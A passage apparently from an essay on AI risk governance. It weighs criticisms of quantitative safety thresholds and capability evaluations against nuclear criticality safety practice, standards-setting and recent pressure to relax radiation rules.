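Feakins and colleagues agree that an AI equivalent of these levels could be useful, but they mention long-standing reservations about the levels themselves and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. Gutfraind and Bier would add that the necessary data rarely exist. These objections explain why AI companies lack such figures, but they do not show that a system without them is safe enough for a weapon or a power grid.

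Capability tests can also help developers decide who may use a model, a purpose to which Khlaaf and Myers West give little weight. A developer may need to know whether the model can help someone make a pathogen before making that decision, and at that stage there may be no particular application to certify. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, but they object to using the results as proof that a system is safe.

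Criticality safety only partly fits their history of democratic risk thresholds. Volunteers from the profession wrote ANSI/ANS-8.1, which sets no numerical limit on risk, and the staff responsible for a process decide which accidents are credible. But those volunteers had to reach a consensus, and regulators later made much of their work binding. An AI company that writes its own thresholds can change them without anyone else's agreement, although in Europe it now also has legal duties.

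The nuclear thresholds may be changing too, partly because of AI. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for nuclear power to run data centres is pushing governments to approve plants faster and relax long-standing rules on radiation, including the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. They cite a White House order of May 2025 on reforming the NRC and warn that weaker rules could expose the public to more radiation. The principles they defend concern radiation doses, so relaxing them would not by itself remove the requirement to keep a process subcritical.
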